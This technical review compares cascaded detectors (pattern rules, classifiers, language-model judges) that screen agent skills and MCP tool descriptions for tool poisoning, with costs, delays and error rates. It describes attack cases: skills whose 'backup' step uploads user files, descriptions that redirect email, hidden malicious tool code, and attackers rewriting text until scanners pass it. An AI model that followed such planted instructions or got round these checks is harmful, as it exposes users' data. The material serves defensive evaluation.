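The patterns alone catch 90 per cent of attacks but flag 27.1 per cent of harmless skills, too many for them to be used to block skills automatically. The judge removes nearly all of those false alarms but also clears about 20 real attacks that the patterns had flagged, more than the 15 that the patterns miss.

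The cascade missed about five more attacks than a judge that reads every file, with recall falling from 0.804 to 0.769. It also raised about nine fewer false alarms, with the false-positive rate falling from 1.76 to 1.13 per cent, and needed a third as many calls. The judge's input fell by 77 per cent, from 3.02 million tokens to 0.70 million. Most of that saving comes from skipping files. If the escalated files were of average length, skipping the rest would have saved 67 per cent even if the judge had read the escalated files in full instead of in excerpts.

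In a registry of 10,000 skills, 10 of them malicious, having the judge read everything would cost about $57, and the cascade would cost about $12. These figures assume the mid-range prices, 500 tokens of instructions and 100-token answers. The cascade would also raise 63 fewer false alarms, saving another $262 of human work, but it would miss 0.35 more malicious skills. It would therefore save roughly $870 for each extra miss.

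The figure depends mostly on the number of false alarms, which varied widely. SkillGate raised 7, 24 and 20 in three runs over three weeks, although the patterns escalated the same files each time. About seven harmless skills set off an alarm in every run, while others did so only sometimes. OpenAI may also have updated the model between runs. If the difference in false alarms was due to chance, the cascade saves only about $130 for each extra miss, and many operators would rather pay for the full reading. A registry that judges a borderline skill once and stores the verdict may also be keeping a result that was due to chance.

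An operator can also catch some of the missed attacks, without further calls, by lowering the confidence threshold. Lowering it from 0.7 to about 0.14 raises SkillGate's recall to 0.824 and its false-positive rate to 1.33 per cent, which means about eight more attacks caught and three more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found this threshold on the test data, so it would probably work less well on new skills.

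### SkillGate's delay, and another way to choose excerpts

SkillGate took 139 milliseconds to review a skill with no match and 2,208 milliseconds to review one that went to the judge. The average was 818 milliseconds, but almost no individual wait was close to that. Someone who installs one harmless skill has a 73 per cent chance of noticing no delay and a 27 per cent chance of waiting about two seconds, which is tolerable during an installation.

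Yang and colleagues describe SkillGate as 7.7 times as fast as Cisco's skill scanner with its language-model option, which took 6.281 seconds per file. Cisco's scanner is a different program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SkillGate's filter. SkillGate's own judge takes about 2.1 seconds per call. If it also took that long to read a whole file, the filter would reduce the average delay by a factor of about 2.5.

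Pattern matching takes longer on skills than the 0.63 milliseconds that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured on shorter texts, but it's still quick and inexpensive. Hou and Yang ran their first stage on a small computer that cost $440. Each skill took 37.6 milliseconds on average, and 95 per cent finished within 126.6 milliseconds, so the 49,592 skills in their registry would take about half an hour.

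*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a system that chooses excerpts by attention instead of by patterns. A small language model reads the whole skill and ranks its passages by how strongly they draw the model's attention as instructions, and the judge reads only the top passages. The system found about as many malicious skills as a capable judge reading every skill in full, with 2.8 times fewer input tokens for the judge. SkillGate's reduction is larger, at 4.3 times, but the attention method can find an instruction in ordinary words that matches no pattern. The operator of the attention method also has to pay for the small model to read everything.

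Excerpts save little on tool descriptions, and SkillGate's patterns might also miss more attacks there, because the patterns mainly match commands, passwords and encoded text. An attacker can write an instruction to send all email to a different address, as in the Invariant Labs experiment, without using any of these.

### A small classifier between the patterns and the judge

Pattern rules have done poorly in tests on tool descriptions. Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, applied the rules from Cisco's MCP Scanner to 142 descriptions. The rules caught 10 of 48 malicious descriptions and flagged 6 of 94 harmless ones. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a worse result for the same scanner's rules on 1,907 agent sessions, with a recall of 15.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 16.3 per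 cent. The rules were therefore no more likely to flag a tampered server than an untouched one. Some of those attacks changed only the server's code, which a review of descriptions could not detect, but the rules also missed malicious instructions in unfamiliar wording. Even with a perfect judge, a cascade that sent it only these rules' matches would miss about four attacks in five.

A small classifier could catch much of what the rules miss. Mattsson and colleagues trained three kinds on tool descriptions, and all three sorted all 142 test descriptions correctly. The simplest, a support vector classifier, weighs the words in a text. The other two, BERT and BiLSTM, are neural networks that also use word order.

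The team doesn't report how long the classifiers took. The closest available timing is 55 milliseconds for MCP-Guard's E5 classifier, and BERT would probably take about as long on similar hardware. A classifier that only weighs words does far less computation and should be much faster, even without a graphics card.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. All the malicious descriptions came from one collection, MCPTox, while the harmless ones came from well-known repositories and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian. A classifier can score well on such data by recognising the style of the collection. BERT associated "must", "should" and "will" with attacks, and "get", "about" and "details" with harmless tools. But an honest developer may well write that a user must log in first, and an attacker can phrase an instruction as a suggestion. The test was also so small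 that a perfect score on its 48 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 per cent. A perfect score on its 94 harmless descriptions is compatible with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, or 300 false alarms in the registry of 10,000.

A word-based classifier can confidently mistake new kinds of attack for harmless text. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested classifiers on malicious prompts to language models, rather than on tool descriptions, using attack strategies absent from the training data. The word-based classifiers rated 72.2 per cent of these attacks as harmless with high confidence, because they gave almost no weight to words they hadn't seen in training. A cascade that escalates only uncertain cases would never send such attacks to the judge.

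Mamba-130M, a small neural network, did much better, catching 97.5 per cent. But the test had 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones, and the network's precision of 98.7 per cent implies that it flagged about 40 of the harmless ones. With a false-positive rate that high, it would save little as a filter before a judge.

Running both the rules and a classifier is safer for a registry, although Mattsson and colleagues conclude that classifiers make the rules largely obsolete and that there's no need to combine them. The rules take about a millisecond and may catch a known attack that the classifier misclassifies. The judge can then review whatever either of them flags, plus a small random sample of what both clear, which gives the operator some chance of noticing a new kind of attack.

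Mattsson and colleagues' program checks a tool just before the agent calls it. By then the agent's model has already read the description, so a gateway should run the classifier before it passes on the tool list.

### What these test sets can't show

Malicious items make up 9 per cent of SkillGate's test set, 34 per cent of the small classifiers' and 41 per cent of MCP-Guard's. If only one item in a thousand were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, SkillGate's precision would fall from 87.5 per cent to about 6 per cent, and MCP-Guard's from 91.5 to 1.5 per cent.

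Recalculating precision for rarer attacks requires an accurate false-positive rate, and these test sets have too few harmless items to measure a low one. In the registry estimate, human review became cheaper than the mid-range judge only at a false-positive rate below one in a thousand. A researcher would need about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms to show with reasonable confidence that a system has a false-positive rate that low. MCP-Guard's test had 621 harmless items and SkillGate's had 1,500. The harmless items also need to resemble what a registry receives, including clumsy descriptions by beginners and security tools that quote attacks. Descriptions from large companies are probably easier to clear.

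Recall is also uncertain, because it can depend heavily on the choice of data. When a language model writes hundreds of attacks from a few examples or templates, the attacks resemble one another, and a random split puts similar ones in both the training and the test data, which makes the test easier. MCP-Guard's classifier had this advantage. SkillGate caught 97.2 per cent of attacks without a false alarm on the development data that Yang and colleagues used to choose its settings, but only 76.9 per cent of attacks on the benchmark with the same settings.

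The published averages also don't show how long the slowest reviews take, which determines the wait for a session with many tools. MCP-Guard's average of 506 milliseconds could come from a judge that always takes about that long or from one that sometimes takes ten seconds.

Real attackers can also test a description against a scanner and rewrite it until it passes. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know SkillGate is in use and hasn't looked at its patterns, but they have released all 530 as open source.

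## An audit of one cascade's decision records

A cascade can also pass part of its work on to people, and the usual accuracy figures don't show how much. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş released records that do show this for CASCADE, the system behind the earlier laptop timings, covering each decision it made on 5,000 texts. They built CASCADE themselves, and they audited it fairly critically. Of the 3,479 malicious texts, only 1,116 are labeled "tool poisoning", and the 1,521 harmless ones include everyday questions as well as tool descriptions and developers' commands.

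### Three setups on one laptop

The simplest setup uses only the 93 patterns and refuses any text that matches one. The second adds a text-similarity stage, in which a small model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers and the program compares it with 565 stored examples of attacks and harmless requests. A policy stage combines the similarity result and the rules' output into one score. Broadly, the system passes texts that score below 0.36, sends those from 0.36 to 0.49 to a person, and refuses those that score higher. The third setup adds Llama 3 as the judge, but only for texts in the middle band that the similarity stage also marks as ambiguous.

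All three ran on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 36 GB of memory, one text at a time.

| Setup | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Requests per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules alone | 0.63 ms | 2.5 ms | 0.93 ms | 1,077 |
| Rules and text similarity | 11.6 ms | 32 ms | 12 ms | 83.6 |
| The same, with the judge | 34 ms | 3,266 ms | 834 ms | 1.2 |

By the median, the judge adds 23 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. By throughput, it makes the system 69 times slower. Both figures are correct, because CASCADE called the judge on 1,628 texts, or 32.6 per cent, and the median text was not one of them. The mean follows from the two paths:

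```text
without the judge:  3,372 texts × 23.7 ms   =    80 s
with the judge:     1,628 texts × 2,513 ms  = 4,092 s
mean:               4,172 s / 5,000 texts   =   834 ms
```

The third of the texts that went to the judge took up 98 per cent of the time. The 95th percentile of 3.3 seconds understates how slow the judge can be, because it also counts the two thirds that never went to the judge. About 15 per cent of the texts the judge reviewed took longer than that.

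*Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) reports almost the same pattern in a cascade for detecting ransomware. A language-model reviewer handled 31.1 per cent of 12,439 cases. The mean delay rose from 111 milliseconds to 6.6 seconds, and the 95th percentile rose from 218 milliseconds to 22.8 seconds. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.0041.

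### What the judge changed

CASCADE's judge only turned referrals to a person into refusals. It moved no text between "allowed" and "flagged", so detection didn't improve, and recall was 94.8 per cent with or without it.

| Outcome, of 5,000 texts | Rules alone | Rules and text similarity | The same, with the judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allowed | 2,784 | 1,525 | 1,525 |
| Referred to a person | 0 | 3,424 | 1,932 |
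| Refused | 2,216 | 51 | 1,543 |
| Harmless texts referred | 0 | 155 | 106 |
| Harmless texts refused | 92 | 23 | 72 |

The judge changed 1,492 referrals to refusals. Of these, 1,443 were attacks and 49 were harmless. The share of all traffic queued for human review fell from 68.5 to 38.6 per cent.

That saving is worth far more than the judge costs. At the earlier rate of five minutes per item and $50 an hour, a referral costs $4.17, about 1,400 times as much as a call to the mid-range judge. Without the judge, people would need 285 hours to clear the queue from these 5,000 texts, which would cost about $14,300. The judge saves about $6,200 of this and takes 68 minutes of laptop time. If refusing texts without human review is acceptable, the judge saves money overall as long as wrongly refusing a harmless text does less than about $127 of damage.

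Most of the texts in the remaining queue never went to the judge. The similarity stage sent the judge fewer than half of the referrals and sent the other 1,796 straight to a person.

Replacing referrals with automatic decisions can also reduce detections, as *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found in a simulation of security alerts. When a person reviewed every alert, the team did 76 reviews a day and contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. A model that acted on its own when confident cut the reviews to six a day and contained attacks in 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17. Two of its 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity.

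### A judge without the power to clear

The judge classified the text as not malicious in 90 cases, but the policy stage releases a text on that verdict only if a further condition holds. The condition held in none of these cases, so all 90 stayed in the human queue.

Of these, 57 were harmless and 33 were attacks. If the policy stage had accepted every such verdict, CASCADE would have had 57 fewer false positives and 33 more misses. Its false-positive rate would have fallen from 11.7 to 8.0 per cent and its recall from 94.8 to 93.8 per cent. That looks like a poor trade for a security product, and a cautious designer might well refuse it.

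It looks much better with a real registry's proportion of poisoned tools. The next table applies CASCADE's error rates to the earlier catalogue of 10,000 tools, 10 of them poisoned.

| | No judge | Judge as tested | Judge allowed to clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless tools refused | 151 | 473 | 473 |
| Harmless tools referred | 1,018 | 696 | 322 |
| Poisoned tools refused | 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
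| Poisoned tools referred | 9.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Poisoned tools let through | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

As tested, the judge would take 326 tools off the human queue, but 322 of them would be harmless tools it wrongly refused. Fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be correct, compared with 95 per cent on the test set. Letting the judge clear tools would save another $1,560 of human work and miss about 0.1 more poisoned tools, or roughly $16,000 saved for each extra miss. This assumes that people never make mistakes and that the error rates hold for tool descriptions, but the conclusion would hold even if those rates were far off. Where attacks are rare, a judge is mainly useful for clearing false alarms, which CASCADE's policy stage prevented it from doing.

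The escalation rate would be lower in a registry too. The cascade escalated about 43 per cent of the attacks to the judge but only 7 to 10 per cent of the harmless texts. At the rate for harmless texts, the laptop could review the 581,499 tools in the registry estimate in 32 to 44 hours, instead of the 5.6 days implied by 1.2 requests a second. A user with five harmless tools would still wait for the judge in 30 to 41 per cent of sessions if the gateway stored no verdicts.

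A better model wouldn't have helped under the same policy, because a judge can correct a false alarm only if its "harmless" verdict is allowed to release the text. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) make this general point in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*. They tested it on BARBICAN, a second gateway from their group, using 25,000 prompts rather than tool descriptions. BARBICAN sent 7,453 of the prompts to a small classifier in the judge's position. The classifier's verdict could change the outcome for only 152 of them, all attacks, so even a perfect classifier couldn't have corrected any false alarms.

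They then put a much stronger classifier, Prompt Guard 2, in the same position. It correctly recognised 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them. In an earlier stage, where its scores helped decide which prompts to escalate, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions and improved both recall and the false-positive rate. An operator should therefore check what a judge's verdict can change before paying for a better judge.

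Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say the judge in CASCADE could have released at most 115 harmless texts. Even a perfect judge with full power to clear texts could therefore have cut the false-positive rate from 11.7 per cent to no lower than 4.1 per cent.

### How to count a referral

CASCADE can pass a text, refuse it or refer it to a person, so its false-positive rate depends on whether referrals count as flags. Without the judge, it refers 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts and refuses 23. The rate is 11.70 per cent (178 texts) if referrals count and 1.51 per cent if they don't. Research on such systems usually counts referrals, but a company describing its product to customers might count only refusals.

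The choice also decides whether the judge seems to do anything:

| A referral counts as | Recall, without and with the judge | False-positive rate, without and with the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| A flag | 94.8%, 94.8% | 11.70%, 11.70% |
| No flag | 0.8%, 42.3% | 1.51%, 4.73% |
| An error | 0.8%, 42.3% | 11.70%, 11.70% |

By the first count, the judge wastes 68 minutes. By the second, it catches many more attacks but triples the rate of wrongful refusals, and by the third, it is a pure gain. A mixture of counts deserves the most suspicion, such as 94.8 per cent recall reported alongside a 1.51 per cent false-positive rate. Both figures are true of the setup without the judge, but it reaches that recall only by sending 68.5 per cent of its traffic to people.

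Other fields have had the same difficulty. The third count follows a conservative rule from medical testing. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this rule for unclear scans, along with a table that lists positive, unclear and negative results separately. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* reports that forensic researchers have calculated examiners' error rates both with "inconclusive" counted as correct and with it counted as wrong.

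A claim about a cascade's cost or accuracy therefore means little without the referral rate. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested three fast detectors of malicious instructions on 47,611 texts and referred the least certain cases to a language model. To miss no more than 1 per cent of attacks, the combined systems had to refer over 91.8 per cent of the texts. At that rate they also flagged 41 to 46 per cent of the harmless texts, partly because the team had set the reviewing model to put avoiding misses far above avoiding false alarms. The model's reviews took 3.9 seconds on average. If people did the reviewing instead, they would have to read nearly every text to keep the miss rate to 1 per cent.

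### Template-built texts and a single run

CASCADE's results depend heavily on where the test texts came from. Nearly half of the 5,000 texts are copies of others in the set, wrapped in the wording of a tool call. Another 830 are attacks generated from templates. Without the judge, the system caught 99.9 per cent of the template attacks and 97 per cent of the wrapped attacks, but only 86.2 per cent of the original ones.

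The setup with text similarity also did worse on harmless texts in their original form. It raised false alarms that the rules alone did not on 16.8 per cent of the originals, compared with 1.7 per cent of the wrapped texts. Perhaps the system was partly detecting the wrapping. At a false-positive rate of 16.8 per cent, it would refuse or refer about 1,680 harmless tools in the catalogue of 10,000, instead of 1,170. The wrapped texts therefore made the system look cheaper as well as more accurate.

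Many of the new false alarms came from texts that had nothing to do with tools. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at a random sample and found questions about repairing a cracked pipe and about a company's customer-service number. So the false-alarm rate for real tool descriptions could be higher or lower. At least one text labelled harmless was actually a request for software to hijack a car's controls.

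Although 27 per cent of the texts duplicate another in the set, removing the duplicates changed no accuracy measure by as much as one percentage point. However, the developers had access to these 5,000 texts when they chose the score thresholds, so none of the accuracy figures comes from fresh data.

The timings come from one run of each setup. They exclude the time to load the models, and the program had already filled its cache for the text comparison. A server that handles many requests at once would have higher throughput, and a busy one would have queues that this test couldn't measure. Llama 3 is also an old model now, and the laptop ran a compressed version of it.

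### What a cascade's authors should publish

Few published tests contain enough to repeat these calculations. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences, MCP-Guard and CASCADE among them, and found none that reported how many of the texts reaching a later stage were attacks. To judge what a cascade costs, a buyer or a registry's operator needs:

- The number of harmless and malicious items that the system allowed, refers and refuses, as separate counts. Anyone can then apply whichever counting rule suits them.
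- The escalation rate for harmless items alone, since nearly everything in a real registry is harmless.
- The share of items sent to people, how long each takes and how often the people are right. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), on security alerts, reports the share sent to analysts and advises reading it together with the miss rate. CASCADE's audit measured neither the reviewers' time nor their accuracy.
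- What the judge's verdict can change, and how many harmless items it could release.
- Results with the judge's answer fixed at "malicious" and then at "safe". Simply switching the judge off is ambiguous, because the items it would have read must go somewhere. In BARBICAN, this changed anywhere from 12 to 674 decisions, depending on where they went.
- The median and 95th percentile of the delay with and without a call to the judge, and the number of requests running at once.
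- The tokens per call, including hidden reasoning, or the model, hardware and running time if the judge is local.
- Recall and the false-positive rate for original and generated texts separately.
- The decision on each item. CASCADE's code and settings name four different thresholds for referral, and the supplied deployment files set 0.42. The authors could establish that the run had used 0.36 only from a pattern in the recorded scores. The records also show that all 23 harmless texts refused without the judge scored too low for the refusal threshold, and that other rules in the system had refused them.

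## Whether dearer reviewers catch more

Operators can spend more on review by having a model read more of each item or by choosing a more expensive model. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026; not the Yang who led SkillGate) compared six detectors that differ in how much they read, and ran four of them with three models at very different prices. Their November comparison used 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, but no tool descriptions. Of the malicious skills, 243 came from public registries, and researchers made the other 643 for five existing test sets.

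### From pattern rules to agents

Two of the detectors, ClawHub-Mod and skillscan-security, use only rules. ClawHub-Mod is the team's name for the checks that ClawHub, a large public registry of skills, wrote for its own uploads. The rules in skillscan-security also look for suspicious combinations, such as reading a secret and contacting an outside address.

Cisco's skill-scanner applies rules and can then put the skill's contents into a single prompt for a language model. NVIDIA's skillspector also starts with rules, but it then runs three specialised prompts on each file and makes a further model call to review all the findings from the rules and prompts. The team tested both detectors with and without the model.

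The last two are agents that open and search a skill's files themselves. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gathers context, audits the files and then reviews its own findings. Skill-vetter is itself a skill, and the team had the coding agent Claude Code follow its written checking procedure.

The team ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on its own graphics cards and bought access to GPT-5.4. It priced all three at the rates of OpenRouter, which resells access to models. The figures below are averages per skill.

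| Detector | Model | Tokens | Seconds | Cost | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ClawHub-Mod | none | 0 | 0.05 | – | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | none | 0 | 25.0 | – | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | none | 0 | 4.0 | – | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 11,300 | 69.3 | $0.0004 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-scanner | DeepSeek-V4 | 9,400 | 68.9 | $0.0013 | 94.1% | 17.6% |
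| skill-scanner | GPT-5.4 | 8,200 | 21.6 | $0.031 | 88.1% | 16.6% |
| skillspector | none | 0 | 1.0 | – | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillspector | Qwen3.6 | 73,200 | 160.0 | $0.0032 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| skillspector | DeepSeek-V4 | 65,600 | 134.4 | $0.010 | 85.8% | 10.3% |
| skillspector | GPT-5.4 | 49,300 | 20.5 | $0.16 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 95,400 | 77.8 | $0.0012 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | DeepSeek-V4 | 115,600 | 137.3 | $0.0072 | 92.4% | 7.1% |
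| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 175,600 | 69.7 | $0.51 | 94.6% | 30.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 306,200 | 115.9 | $0.0047 | 87.5% | 13.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | DeepSeek-V4 | 209,000 | 271.0 | $0.017 | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 169,500 | 109.5 | $0.55 | 86.1% | 8.5% |

Paying for at least a cheap model is clearly worthwhile. Scanners using rules alone missed at least 48 per cent of the attacks, except for skillscan-security, which missed fewer but flagged half of the harmless skills. Adding the cheapest model raised skill-scanner's recall from 36 to 95 per cent for 0.04 cents.

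When run with a model, every detector took at least 20 seconds, long enough for someone installing a skill to notice. SkillGate takes about a tenth as long when it calls its judge.

### What the extra money bought

Among the twelve pairings of a detector with a model, those that used more tokens, time or money were no more accurate. Yang and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings match exactly, −1 if one reverses the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, had a correlation of −0.23 with tokens and −0.35 with time. The same calculation on the table's dollar costs gives −0.43. Using recall instead of F1 gives −0.15 for dollar costs, which is close to no relation.

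The twelve pairings show that a higher price does not guarantee better detection. AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 costs 477 times as much as skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, but it catches fewer attacks and raises more false alarms.

Twelve pairings of detector and model are too few to show that spending more makes detection worse. Even if time and accuracy were unrelated, that many pairings would produce a correlation of 0.35 or stronger, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The pairings also aren't independent, since each detector appears three times and each model four times. Nor did the team vary spending on its own. Detectors that use more tokens also have different instructions and different rules for blocking, and any of these differences could explain their scores. Testing whether extra reading helps would require running one detector and one model with several token limits.

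Comparing models within each detector keeps the design fixed. Replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 multiplied the price by 51 to 436, depending on the detector. Recall fell by 7 percentage points in skill-scanner and by 1.4 in AI-Infra-Guard. It rose by 1.6 points in skill-vetter, but the false-positive rate there rose from 6.3 to 30.8 per cent. Only skillspector caught many more attacks with the more expensive model, but its false-positive rate tripled.

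A later test in the same study is the best argument for the expensive model. The team ran skill-vetter on SkillSafetyBench, a collection it had not used before, with 154 malicious and 112 harmless skills. GPT-5.4 caught 66 per cent of the malicious skills, DeepSeek-V4 33 per cent and Qwen3.6 only 29 per cent.

The value of GPT-5.4 therefore depends heavily on which attacks an operator expects. Suppose that one skill in a hundred is malicious and that clearing a false alarm costs $4.17, as before. Replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 in skill-vetter then costs about $200 for each extra malicious skill caught if the attacks resemble those in SkillSafetyBench, and about $9,500, mostly for clearing false alarms, if they resemble those in the main test set. Because attackers adapt, the main test set isn't necessarily the better guide to the attacks an operator will face.

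### Who has the last word on a finding

Detectors also differ in what the model may do with the rules' findings. In skill-scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity, but it can't remove any. The rules alone blocked 71 harmless skills, and adding a model raised the number to between 98 and 105. Even a perfect model would have left those 71 false alarms in place. CASCADE's judge had the same weakness.

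The final model call in skillspector can discard findings. Skillspector's rules alone blocked 102 harmless skills. Adding Qwen3.6 reduced that number to 41, and adding DeepSeek-V4 reduced it to 61. Adding GPT-5.4 raised it to 131 because the model added more false alarms than it removed.

Letting the model discard findings can also reduce recall. In 109 cases across the three models, most of them with Qwen3.6, skillspector cleared a malicious skill that its rules had blocked. The rules alone caught 96 per cent of one collection of real attacks, but only 48 per cent when combined with Qwen3.6. A registry could limit this by having a person review any skill that the rules block and the model clears.

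The detectors often found the attack but let the skill through anyway. Among the four detectors that used a model, such cases made up 64 to 90 per cent of the misses that the team could explain. In 151 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter identified the malicious behaviour in its report but didn't reject the skill. The most common reason, in 92 cases, was that the skill contained malicious instructions but no executable code. This is a bad reason to approve a skill, because an agent can follow written instructions without any code. Reading more files wouldn't have prevented these misses.

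Better instructions helped more. The team added two blocks of text to skill-vetter's procedure. One tells the model not to dismiss an attack it has identified for such reasons, and the other describes sensitive behaviour that serves a legitimate purpose. On 300 skills the team had set aside, half of them malicious, GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from 66 to 9 and its misses from 11 to 6. But on SkillSafetyBench, Qwen3.6 missed slightly more attacks with the new text than without it. The new text should add little to the 175,600 tokens used per skill.

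### One pass over a skill registry

Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub. They also report that SkillsMP, a directory without its own scanner, indexes more than four million skill files. The table shows the costs per skill multiplied by these totals. It also shows the test's error rates applied to ClawHub, assuming that 1% of its skills (851) are malicious.

| Detector and model | ClawHub | SkillsMP | False alarms, ClawHub | Cost of clearing them | Attacks missed, of 851 |
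|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | $34 | $1,600 | 15,000 | $62,000 | 41 |
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | $99 | $4,600 | 5,300 | $22,000 | 60 |
| skill-scanner, GPT-5.4 | $2,600 | $123,000 | 14,000 | $58,000 | 101 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 | $47,000 | $2.2 million | 7,100 | $30,000 | 118 |

A review with a higher model bill can cost less overall. Compared with skill-scanner on the same model, skill-vetter adds $65 to the model bill and saves about $40,000 of human work. It also misses 19 more malicious skills, so it saves about $2,100 per extra miss. A registry that can't pay people to check 5,300 skills might show users a warning instead, but users who see many false warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

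The $34 may be too low. OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026) lists Qwen3.6 at about $0.16 per million input tokens and $0.97 per million output tokens. At those prices, skill-scanner's 11,300 tokens would cost at least $0.0018, and the pass over ClawHub would cost at least $155. A cheaper host, a later price cut or a discount for repeated text could explain the difference. Even $155 is small compared with the cost of clearing false alarms.

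A registry would also have to run many reviews at once. The slowest pairing takes 271 seconds per review, so it would need 267 days to review every skill on ClawHub one at a time, but less than three days with a hundred reviews running in parallel.

Duplicates should reduce the cost of reviewing SkillsMP if the operator stores and reuses verdicts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, collected 110,046 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and skills they couldn't obtain. If SkillsMP as a whole shrank by the same 38 per cent, the most expensive pass would still cost about $1.4 million.

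Some stored verdicts would change if the detector were run again. Yang and colleagues ran each of the four detectors three times with Qwen3.6. Depending on the dataset, skill-vetter's verdict changed between runs for 2.5 to 33 per cent of skills, and AI-Infra-Guard's for 11 to 64 per cent. The F1 scores hardly changed, because verdict changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A registry can run a cheap detector three times and take the majority verdict. Three runs of skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 cost less than a hundredth of one run of AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4.

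### Two other studies, and a clash over false alarms

SkillScope looks for actions that the user's request doesn't authorise or need, such as sending a report to an outside address when the user only wanted to see it. Some of the skills it flags are careless rather than malicious. SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code and asks a model which of them seem out of place. It then generates realistic requests and runs the skill with and without each suspicious action.

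On 200 skills, this took 5,451 calls to GPT-5.1 and an average of 46,690 tokens per skill. That average includes rewriting the skills to restrict the unnecessary actions. Without the rewriting, it is about 37,400 tokens. At the mid-range prices in the registry estimate, that would cost about nine cents per skill, or $8,000 for ClawHub.

In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model mainly to translate a skill's written instructions into simple program statements, such as reading a file or sending data to an address. Their program, SCS, links these statements to the skill's scripts, then uses fixed rules to trace whether sensitive data can reach an untrusted destination. This can reveal an attack split between text and code. In one example, a presentation skill's instructions require a "backup" step, and the backup script uploads the user's file to a stranger's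 server.

SCS used 13.7 million tokens on 234 skills, averaged over five models, or about 58,500 per skill. That is close to SkillScope's total and within skillspector's range. AI-Infra-Guard used 56.9 million tokens on the same skills, or about 243,000 each, which fits the 169,500 to 306,200 in the November comparison. The extra reading again bought nothing visible, since AI-Infra-Guard's average F1 score was 82.9 per cent and SCS's was 86.9. (SCS's developers ran this test themselves.)

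The two studies report consistent token counts but different error rates. The table gives both studies' results for three detectors with GPT-5.4. The October false-positive rates follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| Detector, with GPT-5.4 | Recall, October | Recall, November | False-positive rate, October | False-positive rate, November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| skill-scanner | 98.3% | 88.1% | 57% | 16.6% |
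| skillspector | 99.1% | 94.2% | 61% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 94.0% | 86.1% | 24% | 8.5% |

The choice of harmless skills probably explains much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues took many of theirs from the most-installed skills on ClawHub. Popular skills tend to use passwords, files and outside services, which sets off detectors. In the November study, access to credentials or local files was the most common cause of false alarms. Different software versions may also have contributed.

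The October rates may be closer to the rates a registry would get, because skillspector recommends against installing 45.8 per cent of the skills in ClawHub's published audits. If skill-scanner wrongly flagged 57 per cent of ClawHub's harmless skills, clearing them would cost about $200,000, over three times the figure in the earlier table.

### Why tool descriptions should cost less

A tool description is much shorter than a skill and has no files to explore. In the registry estimate, reviewing one tool takes 1,077 tokens, including the judge's instructions and answer. The skill reviews in the November comparison take from 8,200 to over 300,000 tokens.

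A server with nine tools comes to about 9,700 tokens, so reviewing all its descriptions should cost roughly as much as putting one skill through skill-scanner. The server review comes to 2.7 cents at mid-range prices, and the skill review to 3.1 cents with GPT-5.4. An agent would add little here because it would have nothing to open or search. It would be useful if the reviewer also checked the server's source code, but that could easily cost as much as the most expensive skill reviews.

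None of the studies measured these detectors on tool descriptions, so the comparison covers only price. The detectors' accuracy could be quite different on descriptions, where the reviewer has less context for deciding whether an instruction serves the tool's purpose.

### When the description gives nothing away

A reviewer of descriptions can catch only attacks that leave some sign in the text. In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted hidden malicious code into tools from 139 real MCP servers while keeping the names, descriptions and outputs unchanged. One of these tools still gives the correct time but also copies the settings of devices on the user's internal network.

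The team tested three scanners that inspect tool metadata, from Snyk, Cisco and the open-source project Ramparts. It also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 review records of the agent's work, including each tool's inputs and outputs. None of the five had an F1 score above 0.051. GPT-4.1 scored highest, but it caught only about 2.5 per cent of the malicious tools and flagged 2.1 per cent of the benign ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

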